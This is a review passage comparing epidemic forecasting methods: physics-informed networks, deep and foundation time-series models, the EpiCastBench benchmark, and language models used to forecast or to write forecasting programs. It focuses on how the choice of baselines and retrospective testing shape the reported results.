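### A physics-informed network in London

*A systematic comparison of physics-informed neural networks and mechanistic models* tested a PINN and a conventional random simulation on the same epidemic equations. Both used 16 age groups, an average latency period of 3.7 days and an average infectious period of 2.5 days. Neither received data on lockdowns or mobility. Each week, both methods re-estimated the unknown parameters from all past data, giving recent weeks more weight, and forecast one to four weeks ahead.

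In simulated epidemics with R0 of 1.5 and 2.0, the physics-informed neural network (PINN) and the conventional model both recovered R0 accurately and beat the baseline. The conventional model was slightly more accurate, and the PINN's intervals were too narrow. On real data from London's first COVID-19 wave, from February to July 2020, both did worse than the baseline, but the PINN had a lower error than the conventional model.

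The simulations favoured the models because the models used the same equations that generated the data. In London, the lockdown cut transmission partway through the wave, but neither method had a term for it, and both assumed that R0 was between 1.3 and 3. In a model without age groups, infections with an R0 of 1.3 start to fall only after 23% of people have been infected. The models could therefore reproduce London's decline only through immunity, and this restriction probably harmed the results more than the choice between a neural network and a simulation.

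The test was retrospective and deliberately minimal, so it doesn't show how well a full version of either method could do. It does show that a method can recover parameters accurately in simulation, the usual evidence for PINNs, and still forecast less accurately than repeating the latest value.

### Deep and foundation models on influenza

Developers pretrain a time series foundation model on many series from different fields, then apply it to a new one, with or without further training. In *Understanding Key Features of Time Series Foundation Models from Epidemic Forecasting*, Jafari, Fox and colleagues (2026) compared 17 deep models, including several foundation models, on about twenty years of weekly influenza-like illness data from each of ten US regions. The test was retrospective, but each forecast used only the version of the data available at the time.

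| Mean squared error | 1 week ahead | 4 weeks ahead | Average, 1–4 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARIMA | 0.145 | 1.981 | 0.962 |
| TimeLLM (adapted language model) | 0.394 | 1.050 | 0.724 |
| Chronos-T5-base (foundation model) | 0.151 | 1.247 | 0.683 |
| LSTM, recursive | 0.121 | 0.829 | 0.478 |
| LSTM, four weeks at once | 0.145 | 0.735 | 0.449 |
| PatchTST (Transformer) | 0.129 | 0.722 | 0.439 |
| PatchTST, pretrained on hospital admissions | 0.124 | 0.678 | 0.412 |
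| MultiFoundationCore | 0.118 | 0.627 | 0.382 |

Jafari and colleagues' own model, MultiFoundationCore, which combines several pretrained models, ranked first. Its mean squared error was 15% lower than that of the direct LSTM, which forecasts all four weeks at once. That is about 8% lower in RMSE, a modest gain over a method from 1997. The better neural networks beat ARIMA by a larger margin, but only at longer horizons. One week ahead, ARIMA did exactly as well as the direct LSTM.

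Jafari and colleagues did not include a baseline that repeats the latest value. Four weeks ahead, ARIMA was only slightly better than always predicting the historical average, so beating ARIMA at that horizon is a weak test.

The recursive LSTM did better than the direct one at one week ahead, but its error was 13% higher at four weeks.

Pretraining helped PatchTST whatever the data. Pretraining on hospital admissions for influenza reduced its average error from 0.439 to 0.412, and pretraining on hourly road traffic in California reduced it to 0.422, nearly two-thirds of that gain. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from general patterns in time series, not from knowledge about influenza. The admissions series covers only about the last three seasons, so unless pretraining excluded the weeks in the test period, some of the extra gain from admissions data may come from overlap with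 those weeks.

Less data was available for hospital admissions, about three years, and an LSTM with only a few units had the lowest error of the models trained on admissions alone. Its mean squared error was 27% lower than PatchTST's. When the models also received data on influenza-like illness, MultiFoundationCore was ahead again, but by only about 5%. This supports the earlier sections' argument for small networks, although influenza in ten regions still offers more separate waves than one country's first year of COVID-19.

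More frequent retraining made little difference. Refitting PatchTST every 10 weeks instead of every 200 reduced its average error by 4%. Performance fell more when the models were tested on regions they had not trained on, with an average error of 0.609 for the LSTM and 0.449 for PatchTST.

### Forty datasets and a weak baseline

In *EpiCastBench*, Panja, Li and colleagues (2026) ran 15 models on 40 public datasets covering eight diseases, including COVID-19, dengue, influenza and measles. The series range from 60 to 2,088 observations. The models forecast 7, 14 and 30 days ahead for daily data, up to 12 weeks ahead for weekly data, and up to 24 months ahead for monthly data.

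Two foundation models, Google's TimesFM and Amazon's Chronos-2, had the lowest median errors at every horizon, and the difference between them was not statistically significant. Neither needed training on the epidemic data. Random forests, XGBoost and other conventional machine-learning methods came next. They were competitive over short horizons and sometimes did better than the foundation models on short series with many zeros. The LSTM was moderately accurate, but its results varied widely between datasets. All the models that needed training used default settings, and Panja and colleagues say tuning could improve these models' results.

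The naive baseline had the highest median error at every horizon. But in the hub's live test of case forecasts, 15 of 22 models failed to beat the same kind of baseline. Several differences between the tests help explain the contrast.

The hub used weekly totals, while 19 of the 40 datasets in EpiCastBench contain daily COVID-19 counts. The count from a quiet day is a poor forecast for the rest of the week. In Romania, the average Monday count was 2,461 and the average over all days was 3,877. If infections were flat, repeating Monday's count for the next seven days would give a mean absolute error of about 1,416, or 37% of the average day. Repeating the count from the same weekday a week earlier would give no error. For the monthly dengue data, the equivalent baseline would repeat last year's season. Neither of these baselines is among the 15 models, so part of the foundation models' lead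 over the baseline comes from cycles that a slightly better baseline would also capture.

Panja and colleagues scored only point forecasts, so the wide intervals that partly explain the hub baseline's good performance did not count. Retrospective testing also helps pretrained models in a way that is hard to measure. The datasets are public and the latest ends in May 2024, before Chronos-2 appeared, so its developers may have used some of them, or similar COVID-19 series, in pretraining. Even if they did not use these exact series, a model pretrained on data from after 2020 can learn what a COVID-19 wave looks like, an advantage that forecasters in March 2020 did not have.

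### Language models as forecasters

Language models can take in information that a time-series model can't. In *Context-Aware Hospitalization Forecasting Evaluations for Decision Support using LLMs*, Makkuni and Joshi (2026) tested retrospectively whether this helps to forecast the number of COVID-19 hospital patients one week ahead in 60 Pennsylvania counties. In the simplest version, the prompt contains the county's name, the last eight weekly values and a request for the next one.

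These direct forecasts followed the broad trends but did not consistently beat simple statistical methods such as repeating the latest value. A hybrid version did better. In it, the language model predicted next week's intensive-care beds, ventilator use and internet searches for loss of smell and taste, and a standard statistical model (ARX) used those predictions to forecast the number of patients. This reduced some of the large errors that ARX made without the language model, although simpler methods sometimes beat both.

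ARX was easy to improve on because it has five coefficients (an intercept and one each for last week's value and the three extra variables) and only eight weeks of data to fit them. With so few observations, it is likely to fit noise, and a more stable input may help for that reason alone.

Repeating the latest value, on the other hand, was unusually hard to beat, because each weekly figure was a 14-day average that shared seven days with the one before. If the number of patients is steady at 100 and then jumps to 120 for a week, the average rises only to 110, so a forecast of 100 misses the 20% rise but is off by only 9%. The language model's training text may also have included published COVID-19 figures for Pennsylvania, since the data end in January 2022, and this would have given it some information about the outcome.

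Language models can also write forecasting programs rather than forecast directly. *An AI system to help scientists write expert-level empirical software* (2025), by a Google team led by Aygün and Belyaeva, describes a system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program and a search algorithm builds on the versions that score best. The system produced 14 programs that forecast US COVID-19 hospital admissions with a lower WIS than the CDC hub's ensemble.

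The ensemble is much harder to beat than a naive baseline, since it had outperformed nearly every individual team in the earlier live tests. But the ensemble's teams had to commit to their forecasts each week, while the programs were tested retrospectively. A search run after the season can try many programs, and its designers know how the season went. The programs would still need to beat the ensemble in forecasts submitted before the outcome is known.
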